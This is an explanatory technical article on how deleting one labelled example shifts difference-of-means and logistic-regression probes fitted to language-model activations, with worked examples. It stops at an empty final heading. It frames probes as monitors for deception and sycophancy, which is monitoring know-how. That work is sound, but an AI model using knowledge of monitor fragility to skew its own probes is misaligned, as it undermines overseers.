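# How single training examples influence difference-of-means and logistic-regression probes

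## What are the two probes, and what does it mean for one example to influence them?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations to detect whether a concept, such as the truth of a statement, is present in the text the model is processing. The probe consists of one direction in the space of activations, usually with a threshold. Researchers use probes to monitor models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. They also add the direction back into the activations to change what the model writes, which is called steering. They compute the direction from a set of labelled examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand. How much any one example affects the direction depends on the fitting method. The two most common methods are the difference between class means and logistic regression.

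A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. An activation, written x, is one of these vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 coordinates. In the simplest set-up, each prompt contributes one activation and has a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a convenient dataset of true and false statements, with one of each per city. Examples are "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). For the model LLaMA-2-13B, they recorded the activation at layer 15, over the full stop that ends the sentence. They had found this site by patching, which meant copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and looking for the positions where the copy changed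 the model's true-or-false output. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that uses only word patterns stays close to chance on most of these datasets, so a probe that separates true from false statements well on them must use something else in the activations.

### The difference-of-means probe

Let μ₊ be the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones. The difference-of-means probe, also called the mass-mean or difference-in-means probe, is the direction

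θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

and the score of a prompt is the inner product θᵀx. To turn scores into verdicts one needs a boundary. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) places it midway between the average scores of the two classes. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtract the mean activation beforehand and put the boundary at a score of zero, which comes to the same thing when the classes are equally large. The fit has no settings to tune, and an example enters it only through the average of its own class.

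The length of θ is less settled than its direction. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) defines the probe's weights only up to proportionality, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* scales the vector to length one. Both choices discard the vector's original length, which one example could have changed.

### The logistic-regression probe

Logistic regression converts a score into a probability, p(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight vector w and the intercept b are the values that minimise

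−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum is the logistic loss, and an example adds more to it when the probe assigns a low probability to that example's label. The intercept moves the boundary along w without turning it, and some researchers omit the intercept after centring the data.

The last term is the L2 penalty. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and when there are no more examples than coordinates, a plane almost always separates the classes without error. Lengthening a separating w without changing its direction then keeps lowering the loss, so the unpenalised problem has no finite solution. A positive λ ensures a finite solution, and a larger λ gives a shorter w. Notation varies, so a reported penalty value can only be interpreted alongside its formula. Common software uses C = 1/λ. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026)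 averages the loss over N examples and writes the penalty as α‖w‖², which corresponds to λ = 2Nα in the formula above.

Many researchers also standardise the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's training-set mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does so because the variances of the coordinates can differ substantially from layer to layer. It adds that standardising cannot change whether a plane can separate the classes, provided the probe has an intercept. Standardising does change which plane a penalised fit selects. On raw activations, a coordinate with a small spread needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. After standardisation, all coordinates have the same spread, so the penalty no longer favours those that varied more. The resulting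 w applies to the rescaled coordinates, so one has to divide each weight by the corresponding standard deviation before comparing w's direction with a θ computed on raw activations.

### Why Marks and Tegmark prefer the means

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction of a concept even on clean data. In their scenario, truth lies along one direction, and a feature that varies independently of truth from statement to statement lies along another. The two directions are not at right angles.

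A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose that truth shifts an activation by t = (1, 0) and falsehood by −t, while the other feature adds c·v, where v = (0.6, 0.8) and c is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both classes. Averaging removes c, so the class means are t and −t, and the difference of means points along t. Along t, the true statements score between 0.4 and 1.6. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, every true statement scores 0.8 and every false one −0.8, so the smallest distance to the boundary doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. On separable data, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the direction with the widest margin, which here is (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees away from t.

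The tilted probe classifies more statements of this kind better, but it is a worse estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark accept this, and for test data from the same distribution they multiply θ by an inverse covariance matrix, which produces a similar tilt. Their argument for using the plain difference of means also assumes that c has the same average in both classes. Otherwise, θ becomes 2t plus a multiple of v, and in a small dataset one extreme example could cause this.

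The mean-based probe probably became popular less because of this argument than because of an experiment. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model answers as it does for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on the city statements, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two scored almost the same (0.58 and 0.55), and logistic regression did better at moving true statements towards FALSE (0.99 against 0.89). A reproduction with the toolkit *MURANO* (2026) used the 13B model and added negated city statements. The mean-based probe scored 0.88 from false to true and 0.98 from true to false, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original results for that setup.

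Later comparisons are mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested both methods on deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The difference of means steered best for deception and high stakes, as measured by the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. For sycophancy, a logistic probe that learns which tokens to weight did better. The two methods often perform similarly as detectors. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the gap was small in every text register but one, where the difference of means was ahead. Both probes remain in use, so it is useful to know how each responds to a single odd example.

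### Leaving one example out

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, state the question as a counterfactual: what would happen if this training point were absent? The literal answer is the deletion effect. One fits the probe on all n examples, removes example i, fits again, and takes the difference,

Δᵢ = θ₍₋ᵢ₎ − θ,

or the same expression with w. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), this is the oldest measure of influence, which the statisticians Cook and Weisberg called case deletion diagnostics in 1982. Covering a whole dataset takes n + 1 fits. That is hopeless for a large neural network but cheap for a probe, and the answer is unambiguous, because class means are plain averages and the penalised logistic loss has a single minimum.

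The influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example without fitting the probe a second time. It uses the derivative of the fitted parameters with respect to ε, a small change in the example's weight. For a smooth, strictly convex loss, Koh and Liang give this derivative as −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average loss, including any penalty. Each example starts with weight 1/n, so deleting it means setting ε = −1/n, and the estimated change in the parameters is the derivative multiplied by −1/n.

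The estimate and the exact effect can differ noticeably even for an ordinary average. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have mean 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the exact effect is −2. The derivative with respect to the weight of the 10 is 10 − 4 = 6, and multiplying by −1/4 gives an estimate of −1.5. The estimate is linear, but the mean changes along a curve as the weight decreases, so the estimate falls short for the kind of outlying value one would want to check.

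The language model stays fixed throughout. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for example, applies both kinds of probe to fixed representations, so removing a labelled prompt changes the probe but not the activations for the other prompts. Much of the recent literature on influence instead concerns the texts used to train the language model itself. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without selected material to test whether influence scores identify it. They list reasons for caution that hardly apply to a converged probe: neural network training usually stops short of a minimum, the networks' Hessians may not be positive definite, and the leave-one-out effect is sensitive to randomness in retraining.

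If the pipeline centres or standardises the activations, removing an example also changes the means and standard deviations used in that step. A full refit recomputes them, whereas a formula for w alone holds them constant. Centring does not affect θ, because subtracting the same vector from both class means leaves their difference unchanged.

### Vector, angle and score

We can measure how much the probe changed in at least three ways: by the change in its vector, Δ; by the angle between the old and new directions; or by the change in the score of a new prompt, which is Δᵀx plus any change in the intercept. Koh and Liang use the chain rule to extend the calculation to the loss on a test point.

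Suppose a probe is θ = (2, 0). If removing an example adds (0.5, 0), the vector becomes 25 percent longer and its direction does not change. If removal adds (0, 0.5) instead, the vector moves the same distance, but it turns by 14 degrees and lengthens by only 3 percent. In this second case, the score of a new prompt at (3, 0) does not change, while the score of one at (0, 3) rises from 0 to 1.5.

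A probe's ranking of prompts depends only on its direction, since doubling its length doubles every score and preserves their order. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Bajwa and Poesio stress that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Probabilities also depend on the probe's length. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and doubling the length raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98.

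Steering depends on both the vector's direction, which determines what the intervention pushes towards, and its length, which determines how hard it pushes. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the intervention adds the mean difference multiplied by a chosen strength of 4, 8 or 12, so an example that lengthens the vector also strengthens the intervention. Bajwa and Poesio instead calibrate the vector so that a coefficient of 1 closes the gap between the average scores of the two classes. For the difference of means, this calibration returns θ unchanged, so single examples still influence its length. For logistic regression, it replaces the length of w with one that the class means determine.

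In high dimensions, the angle between two probes can be a poor measure of how differently they behave. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes for different types of truth in a space of 8,192 dimensions, where the variance of the data lay in fewer than 100. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that weights directions by how much the activations vary along them explained 98 percent. A single example might therefore turn a probe by many degrees and leave the ranking almost intact, if it turns the probe toward directions along which the activations barely vary.

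### Settings differ from paper to paper

The difference of means has almost no settings, but logistic regression has several, and there is no standard configuration. Bajwa and Poesio use λ = 10 on standardised activations without an intercept. The baseline probes in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) use C = 0.1, also with standardised inputs and no intercept, which is the same setting under the usual convention. *HalluTracer* (2026) uses C = 1, a penalty ten times weaker, on standardised outputs of single attention heads (components within a layer). *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports a penalty of 10⁻³ on standardised features, and Mallen and colleagues also fix theirs at 10⁻³. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation,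 and they omit the intercept. Some of their data are the same city statements that Marks and Tegmark use.

These choices can determine whether a study finds an effect. Ying and colleagues tried penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴ and chose 10⁻⁴ for their main model. They found that the training that turns a base model into a chat model moves the direction for sycophantic lying away from those for other kinds of falsehood, but for two pairs of Qwen models this appeared only when they raised the penalty to 1. If the penalty can create or remove an effect that depends on a whole dataset, the influence of one example on a logistic probe probably doesn't depend only on the example, so any figure for that influence should be reported with the penalty and the scaling.

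## How far does one example move a difference-of-means probe?

For the difference of means, the deletion effect has an exact formula. Suppose the example xᵢ belongs to the positive class, which has n₊ members. Their activations sum to n₊μ₊, so without xᵢ the class mean is (n₊μ₊ − xᵢ)/(n₊ − 1), which equals μ₊ − (xᵢ − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1). The negative mean stays where it was. The probe θ = μ₊ − μ₋ therefore changes by

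Δᵢ = −(xᵢ − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1).

The probe subtracts the negative mean, so for a negative example the sign flips, and the change is +(xᵢ − μ₋)/(n₋ − 1).

How far one example moves a difference-of-means probe depends only on the example's deviation from its class mean and the number of examples in that class, not in the whole dataset. The example's distance from the boundary and whether the probe classifies it correctly have no effect, though both matter for logistic regression. With 20 positive and 500 negative examples, a positive example moves the probe about 26 times as far as a negative example equally far from its own class mean.

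### Agreement with the influence function

The influence function estimates that deleting an example x shifts its class mean μ by −(x − μ)/n, where n is the class size. The exact shift is n/(n − 1) times as large. That makes it about 33 percent larger than the estimate for the four numbers in the earlier example, 2 percent larger for a class of 50, and 0.4 percent larger for a class of 250.

The influence function's estimate has exactly the right direction. If the example's weight w falls from 1 to 0 while the others keep weight 1, the class mean is μ + (w − 1)(x − μ)/(n − 1 + w). The mean moves along a straight line through activation space, faster as w approaches 0. The influence function therefore ranks the members of one class in the same order as refitting does.

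Neither version has an upper limit on how far one example can move the difference of means. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) describes the influence function of the sample mean as unbounded, so a distant enough example can move the mean by any amount. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) found an economic example when they re-analysed a trial of small loans with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit, a difference between two group means, was −4.55 dollars per fortnight. One household's influence score predicted that removing it would raise the estimate by 4.95, and when they removed it and refitted, the estimate rose to 0.4. If the groups were about equally large, that household's profit must have been about 41,000 dollars from its group's mean. The original estimate was also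 small, with a standard error of 5.88, so a modest shift was enough to reverse its sign.

### Where the norm comes in

The deletion formula has no separate weight for the length of an activation. An activation's length matters only through the length of its deviation, and expanding the square shows how the two are related:

‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖μ‖² − 2‖x‖‖μ‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between x and μ. If the class mean is about as long as x and points the same way, the last term cancels most of the first two. Take a class mean of length 100. An activation of length 102, at 5 degrees to the mean, deviates from it by 9. An activation of length 60, at 60 degrees, deviates by 87. The shorter activation moves the probe almost ten times as far.

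A large vector that all activations share may account for most of their length, but centring removes it without changing θ or any deviation, so it has no influence.

An activation's deviation from its class mean is at least the difference between ‖x‖ and ‖μ‖, whatever the activation's direction. If ‖μ‖ is 100, an activation of length 1,000 deviates by at least 900. A high-norm prompt, whose activation is much longer than the others, therefore always has a large deviation, but a prompt whose activation is long only because all activations in the dataset are long may be harmless.

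### Stretching and turning the probe

What a shift does to the probe depends on its direction. Let u = θ/‖θ‖ be the unit vector along the probe, and split the deviation of a positive example into a part along u and a perpendicular part r:

xᵢ − μ₊ = a·u + r.

After the deletion, the probe is

(‖θ‖ − a/(n₊ − 1))·u − r/(n₊ − 1).

If r is zero, only the probe's length changes, unless the shift is large enough to reverse θ. Removing a positive example that scores above its class average shortens the probe, and removing one that scores below average lengthens it. The reverse is true for negative examples.

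The perpendicular part turns the probe. The tangent of the angle is ‖r‖ / ((n₊ − 1)‖θ‖ − a), provided that the denominator is positive. When the shift is small compared with θ, the angle in radians is approximately

‖r‖ / ((n₊ − 1)‖θ‖).

The distance between the class means, ‖θ‖, matters as much here as the class size. If the two means are close together, θ is short and one example can change its direction a lot.

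Suppose the positive class has 51 members and mean (6, 2), and the negative mean is (−4, 2), so that θ = (10, 0). One positive activation lies at (26, 102), which deviates from its class mean by (20, 100). Deleting it changes the probe by −(20, 100)/50 = (−0.4, −2). The new probe, (9.6, −2), is 2 percent shorter than the old one and rotated by 11.8 degrees. The approximation gives 100/(50 × 10) = 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. If the deviation had been equally long but pointed along θ, the deletion would have shortened the probe by about a fifth without changing its direction.

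An ordinary example with the wrong label mostly affects the probe's length. If a typical negative example is labelled positive, its deviation from the positive mean is roughly −θ plus the scatter that any example has. The scatter turns the probe no more than it would for a correctly labelled example. The −θ term shortens the probe, so deleting the example from a positive class of 51 makes θ about 2 percent longer.

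### Scores and thresholds

Deleting a positive example xᵢ changes the score of a new prompt z by −(xᵢ − μ₊)ᵀz/(n₊ − 1). The change is largest for prompts with a large component along xᵢ − μ₊, the deleted example's deviation from the positive mean.

A verdict also depends on the threshold. The midpoint threshold equals

t = θᵀ(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 = (‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)/2.

Write δ for (xᵢ − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1), so that the deletion moves the positive mean from μ₊ to μ₊ − δ. Substituting this into the formula for t gives the exact change in the threshold:

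−μ₊ᵀδ + ‖δ‖²/2.

The second term is quadratic, so doubling the deviation quadruples it. It raises the threshold whichever way the deviation points. For a negative example, the change is μ₋ᵀδ − ‖δ‖²/2, with δ computed from the negative class, so the quadratic term lowers the threshold. An influence function leaves this term out. *Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimators* gives the influence function for a smooth function g of a mean as g′(mean)(x − mean), which is linear in the deviation.

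Combining the two changes gives the change in how far z lies above the threshold:

−δᵀ(z − μ₊) − ‖δ‖²/2.

All that matters about the new prompt is the position of z relative to the positive mean, because a midpoint threshold assigns each prompt to the class with the nearer mean, and the deletion moves only the positive mean.

In the example with 51 positive activations, the threshold starts at 10. Deleting the odd activation lowers it by 6.4 through the linear term and raises it by 2.08 through the quadratic term, so it ends at 5.68. Before the deletion, a new prompt at (2, 8) scores 20, and the probe classifies it as positive. Afterward it scores 3.2, which is 2.48 below the new threshold, so the probe classifies it as negative. The influence function gives a gap of only 0.2 below the threshold, mainly because it omits the quadratic term.

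### Removing several examples at once

The derivation works equally well for a group S of positive examples. The remaining n₊ − |S| activations have a mean that differs from μ₊ by minus the sum of the removed deviations, divided by the number that remain:

Δ_S = −Σ_{i∈S} (xᵢ − μ₊) / (n₊ − |S|).

If the group includes examples from both classes, we compute a term for each class and subtract the negative class's term from the positive class's.

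The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates, so it divides by n₊ instead of n₊ − |S|. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) states that the first-order approximation should be accurate for a single point, but treats removing a constant fraction of the data as a large perturbation. For a class mean, the estimated change has exactly the right direction but is too small. After removing a fifth of the class, the exact effect is 1.25 times the estimate, regardless of class size.

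Broderick and colleagues find the most influential set of a given size by sorting the examples by first-order score and taking those at one end. For a difference of means and the raw score of one new prompt, this finds the true optimum within a class, because every set of that size has the same divisor. Sorting by the length of the deviation may not find the optimum, because two long deviations in opposite directions cancel, and removing both examples may leave θ almost unchanged. With near-duplicates, the effect of removing one example understates the effect of removing the group. If a class of 50 contains five paraphrases of one odd prompt, removing one shifts the mean by 1/49 of their common deviation, but removing all five shifts it by 5/45, more than five times as far.

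Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured what happens when many examples are bad. They computed difference-of-means vectors from 800 pairs of activations per behaviour, replaced or relabelled up to 40 percent of the pairs, and compared the result with the vector from the clean pairs. The averages predict a different outcome for each kind of corruption:

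| Change to a share α of the pairs | Expected probe | What Anderson and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of random character strings in both classes | (1 − α)θ | Shorter, almost no rotation |
| Positive and negative labels swapped | (1 − 2α)θ | Much shorter, little rotation |
| Pairs for another behaviour, with mean difference θ′ | (1 − α)θ + αθ′ | Turned towards the other behaviour, with a changed length |

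The prediction in the first row is for random strings with the same mean activation in both classes, and the one in the second row is for typical swapped pairs. The measurements fit these predictions well. The researchers also added outliers directly in activation space to rotate the vector by chosen angles. Steering became weaker as the angle grew, though results varied widely between runs, and they concluded that a cone of directions works for steering. A rotation of a few degrees from one example may therefore have little effect on steering.

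### Matched pairs

Many datasets, like the city statements, consist of matched pairs. The probe is then the average of the difference vectors vᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that the pairing has no effect on the vector itself, since one can average the differences or subtract the averages and get the same answer. But the pairing does affect what one should delete. Removing a whole pair from n pairs changes the probe by

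Δᵢ = −(vᵢ − θ)/(n − 1).

The vector vᵢ − θ is the positive member's deviation from its class mean minus the negative member's, so any deviation they share cancels. Suppose an obscure city name shifts the true statement by (0, 100) from its class mean and the false statement by (0, 96) from its own. With 51 pairs, deleting only the true statement moves the probe by 2, whereas deleting both moves it by 0.08. Deleting one statement at a time would therefore make this city look 25 times as influential as it is. If the members deviate in opposite directions, their effects add.

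For paired data, an unusually long activation matters only if its partner is not long in the same way. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean of the differences vᵢ is the vector θ that minimises the average squared distance ‖vᵢ − θ‖². Long differences have so much influence because the gradient of squared distance grows in proportion to the distance, so a difference vector ten times as far from θ pulls on it ten times as hard. Im and Li caution that the mean is optimal on average and may suit individual outliers poorly.

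How far a typical pair turns θ depends on how well the differences agree. Braun divided the length of each difference vector by the length of θ for 36 behaviour datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat. An average ratio near 1 means that the differences point the same way. When they disagree, they partly cancel in the average, so θ becomes shorter and the ratio rises. By the rotation formula, a shorter θ is also easier to turn. Consistent with this, Braun found that for behaviours that were easier to steer, the differences agreed better and θ stabilised with fewer pairs.

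In the same experiments, vectors from random subsets of 150 pairs had an average cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 for most of the datasets, which corresponds to an angle below about 18 degrees. Because the error of a random subset shrinks predictably with its size, this gives a rough estimate of the perpendicular part of a typical pair's deviation, which is at most about five times ‖θ‖. Removing a pair at that limit would turn the vector by about half a degree in a set of 500, and by between 5 and 6 degrees in a set of 50. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each direction from about 50 pairs and scales it to length one, so removing a pair can change only the direction's angle. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly chosen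 examples vary widely, while those from 200 to 500 have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another.

These figures describe typical pairs, but some datasets contain pairs that are far from typical. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 500 difference vectors per concept. For one concept in Gemma 3 27B, a small set of the vectors was roughly ten times as long as the rest. Suppose that ten of the 500 vectors have a perpendicular part ten times the typical length of a difference, and that θ is half that typical length. Removing one of them turns the probe by only 2.3 degrees, but removing all ten turns it by 22 degrees if their perpendicular parts all point the same way.

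## How far does one example move a logistic-regression probe?

There is no closed formula for the weights of a logistic-regression probe, so its deletion effect has no exact formula either. A close approximation follows from a condition that holds at the minimum of the penalised loss. Leaving out the intercept for now, the gradient of the loss is zero when

λw = Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ.

The probe is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations, where each activation's weight is proportional to its residual yⱼ − pⱼ, the label minus the fitted probability. Deleting example i removes one term from the right-hand side, so w has to change until the two sides are equal again.

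The Hessian H describes how fast the gradient changes as w moves:

H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)xⱼxⱼᵀ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. Dividing the missing term by this rate gives the influence function's estimate of the deletion effect:

Δᵢ ≈ −H⁻¹(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ.

The general formula of Koh and Liang for an average loss gives the same result, because its factors of n cancel.

This H still contains a term for the deleted example. Subtracting that term before inverting gives one step of Newton's method on the loss of the remaining n − 1 examples. A new matrix inversion for every example would be slow, but the subtracted term has rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison identity reduces the correction to a single number:

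Δᵢ ≈ −H⁻¹(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

The Newton estimate has the same direction as the first-order estimate but is 1/(1 − hᵢ) times as long, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. This factor is 1.11 at a leverage of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) recommends the Newton estimate over the usual influence function, which tends to underestimate deletion effects when the data have many dimensions. The paper credits Daryl Pregibon with observing in 1981 that the Newton step is remarkably accurate for logistic regression.

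*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for ordinary least squares as −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the residual and the rows of X are the inputs. This formula is exact because XᵀX doesn't depend on the fitted coefficients. In logistic regression, the factors p(1 − p) change as the probe moves, so a single step usually misses the new minimum slightly.

A very small dataset shows the size of the error. Suppose ten prompts all have the same one-dimensional activation, x = 1. Eight have label 1, two have label 0, and the probe is fitted without a penalty. The fitted probability is then 0.8 for all ten, so w = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Each prompt has a leverage of 0.1.

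| Deleted prompt | First-order estimate | Newton estimate | Exact change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight positives (residual 0.2) | −0.125 | −0.139 | −0.134 |
| One of the two negatives (residual −0.8) | +0.500 | +0.556 | +0.693 |

The Newton estimate is closer in both rows but still a fifth too small for the negative prompt. statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, a guide to a Python statistics library, similarly notes that one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes and too small for large ones, though large changes still stand out.

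### What each factor does

The residual is the one factor with no counterpart in the difference of means, where every member of a class has the same weight. For a positive example, the residual is 1 − p. At a probe score of 7, it is 0.0009, and deleting the example barely changes the probe. At a score of −7, it is 0.999, about 1,100 times as large. Other things being equal, examples on the wrong side of the boundary therefore have far more influence than equally distant ones on the correct side.

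The example's contribution to the gradient depends on its activation xᵢ. If the residual and H stayed constant, doubling xᵢ would double the change in the probe. In practice, doubling xᵢ also changes the residual and H, because both depend on the fitted probability, which depends on xᵢ.

Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples. Koh and Liang describe the weighted covariance matrix as measuring their "resistance". If the activations vary a lot along some direction, moving w in that direction changes many scores and quickly raises the loss, so the probe moves little. If the activations barely vary along a direction, almost nothing except the penalty limits how far the probe moves.

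Suppose H is diagonal with entries 50 and 2, and a positive example has the activation (3, 1) and a fitted probability of 0.6. Its residual is 0.4, so the first-order estimate of the probe's change is −(0.4 × 3/50, 0.4 × 1/2) = −(0.024, 0.2). The activation is three times as large on the first coordinate as on the second, yet the probe moves about eight times as far along the second. This is because H⁻¹ turns the change towards directions of low variance, whereas a difference-of-means probe always changes along the example's deviation from its class mean.

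Examples contribute unequally to this resistance. An example with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 in H, while one with p = 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099. If the probe classifies nearly all of the training set confidently, the data term in H becomes small and λ supplies much of the resistance. This may be common for language models. *RAPTOR* (2026), which presents a method for fitting logistic probes, reports that labelled activations from these models are often almost linearly separable.

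In 2017, Koh and Liang tested whether both the residual and H⁻¹ are necessary. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, chose a test image of a 7, and computed each training image's influence on the loss for that image. They then recomputed the scores with parts of the formula left out. Without the training-loss factor, which is the size of the residual, many images that had almost no influence appeared to have a lot. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set appeared to help and every 1 to harm, although many of the harmful images were actually 7s. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so neither is the inner product of any two images, and only the labels could determine the sign.

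Activations have negative coordinates, but a similar error could still occur. If all activations share a large common vector, almost all their inner products are positive, so a plain similarity search for influential prompts would mostly sort the prompts by label.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang showed that a few examples can have a large influence when no others resemble them. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The original data contained 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. The researchers removed 20 who were not, so three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The problem was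 not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the child indicator. H⁻¹ would be expected to make the children's influence large, because only those four patients differed from the rest on that feature.

A probe dataset could contain a similar group, such as four prompts in a language that no other prompt uses. If three of them happened to share a label, the probe might learn to associate the language with that label, and each of the four could be highly influential even if it were labelled correctly.

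The last factor, 1/(1 − hᵢ), corrects for the example's own contribution to H. Deleting example i reduces the curvature of the loss along xᵢ, so the probe moves further than the first-order estimate implies. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) interpret the leverage hᵢ as the rate at which the example's fitted probability changes with its label. At a leverage of 0.3, raising the label by 0.01 raises the fitted probability by about 0.003. In the two-dimensional example above, the leverage is 0.24 × (9/50 + 1/2) ≈ 0.16, so the Newton estimate is about 20 percent longer than the first-order one.

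The leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters when there is no penalty, and a penalty makes the sum smaller. A model with three parameters and 1,000 examples therefore has an average leverage of at most 0.003, so the correction hardly matters for most examples. In a probe with 4,096 weights and 500 examples, each leverage is still below 1, but the average can be close to 1 or far below it, depending on the penalty and on how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1.

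### Adding an intercept

Most logistic probes have an intercept b, and the penalty usually does not apply to it. Deleting an example changes b and w together. To find the change in w alone, we can solve the equation for b and substitute the result into the equations for w.

Write vⱼ for pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and V for the sum of all the vⱼ. The weighted mean of the activations is

m = Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ / V.

The substitution replaces every activation by its deviation from m. The Hessian becomes

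H = Σⱼ vⱼ(xⱼ − m)(xⱼ − m)ᵀ + λI,

and the Newton estimate of the change in w is

Δᵢ ≈ −H⁻¹(yᵢ − pᵢ)(xᵢ − m) / (1 − hᵢ),

with hᵢ = vᵢ[1/V + (xᵢ − m)ᵀH⁻¹(xᵢ − m)]. The additional 1/V is there because the example also helps to determine the intercept.

Economists use the same elimination for models with thousands of intercepts, such as one for each worker or firm. Stammann (2017), in *Fast and Feasible Estimation of Generalized Linear Models*, applies a weighted version of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result about removing some variables from a regression, in each Newton step. This subtracts a weighted mean from each group of observations. A probe with a single intercept is the case where all examples form one group. Stammann's model has no penalty, but the elimination also works with a penalty that does not apply to the intercept.

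The point m depends mostly on the examples near the boundary, because v is largest there. It belongs to neither class, and if the two classes have similar shapes and sizes, it lies roughly midway between their means. An example exactly at its class mean has no influence on a difference-of-means probe, but it has some influence on a logistic probe unless its residual is negligible, because its distance from m is about half the distance between the classes.

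If the probe has an unpenalised intercept, adding the same vector to every activation changes neither w nor the effect of deleting any example, just as it leaves the difference of means unchanged. Without an intercept, the shift can change both w and the deletion effects. If the activations are centred first and the probe has no intercept, the formula uses deviations from the plain mean of the training set instead of the weighted mean.

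The following table compares how deleting a positive example affects the two probes, using m and H as defined for a logistic probe with an intercept.

| | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probe | −(x − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1) | −H⁻¹(y − p)(x − m)/(1 − h) |
| Accuracy | Exact | One-step approximation |
| Reference point | Mean of the example's own class | Weighted mean of all examples |
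| Weight of the example | Equal for all members of a class | Its residual |
| Direction of the change | Along the class-mean deviation | Turned by H⁻¹ towards low-variance directions |
| Ratio to the first-order estimate | n₊/(n₊ − 1) | 1/(1 − h) |

The last row describes the same correction in both columns. A class mean is a least-squares fit of a constant, so each of its n₊ members has leverage 1/n₊, and 1/(1 − 1/n₊) equals n₊/(n₊ − 1). The logistic formula needs no sign change for a negative example, because the residual is already negative.

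### Why leverage can mislead

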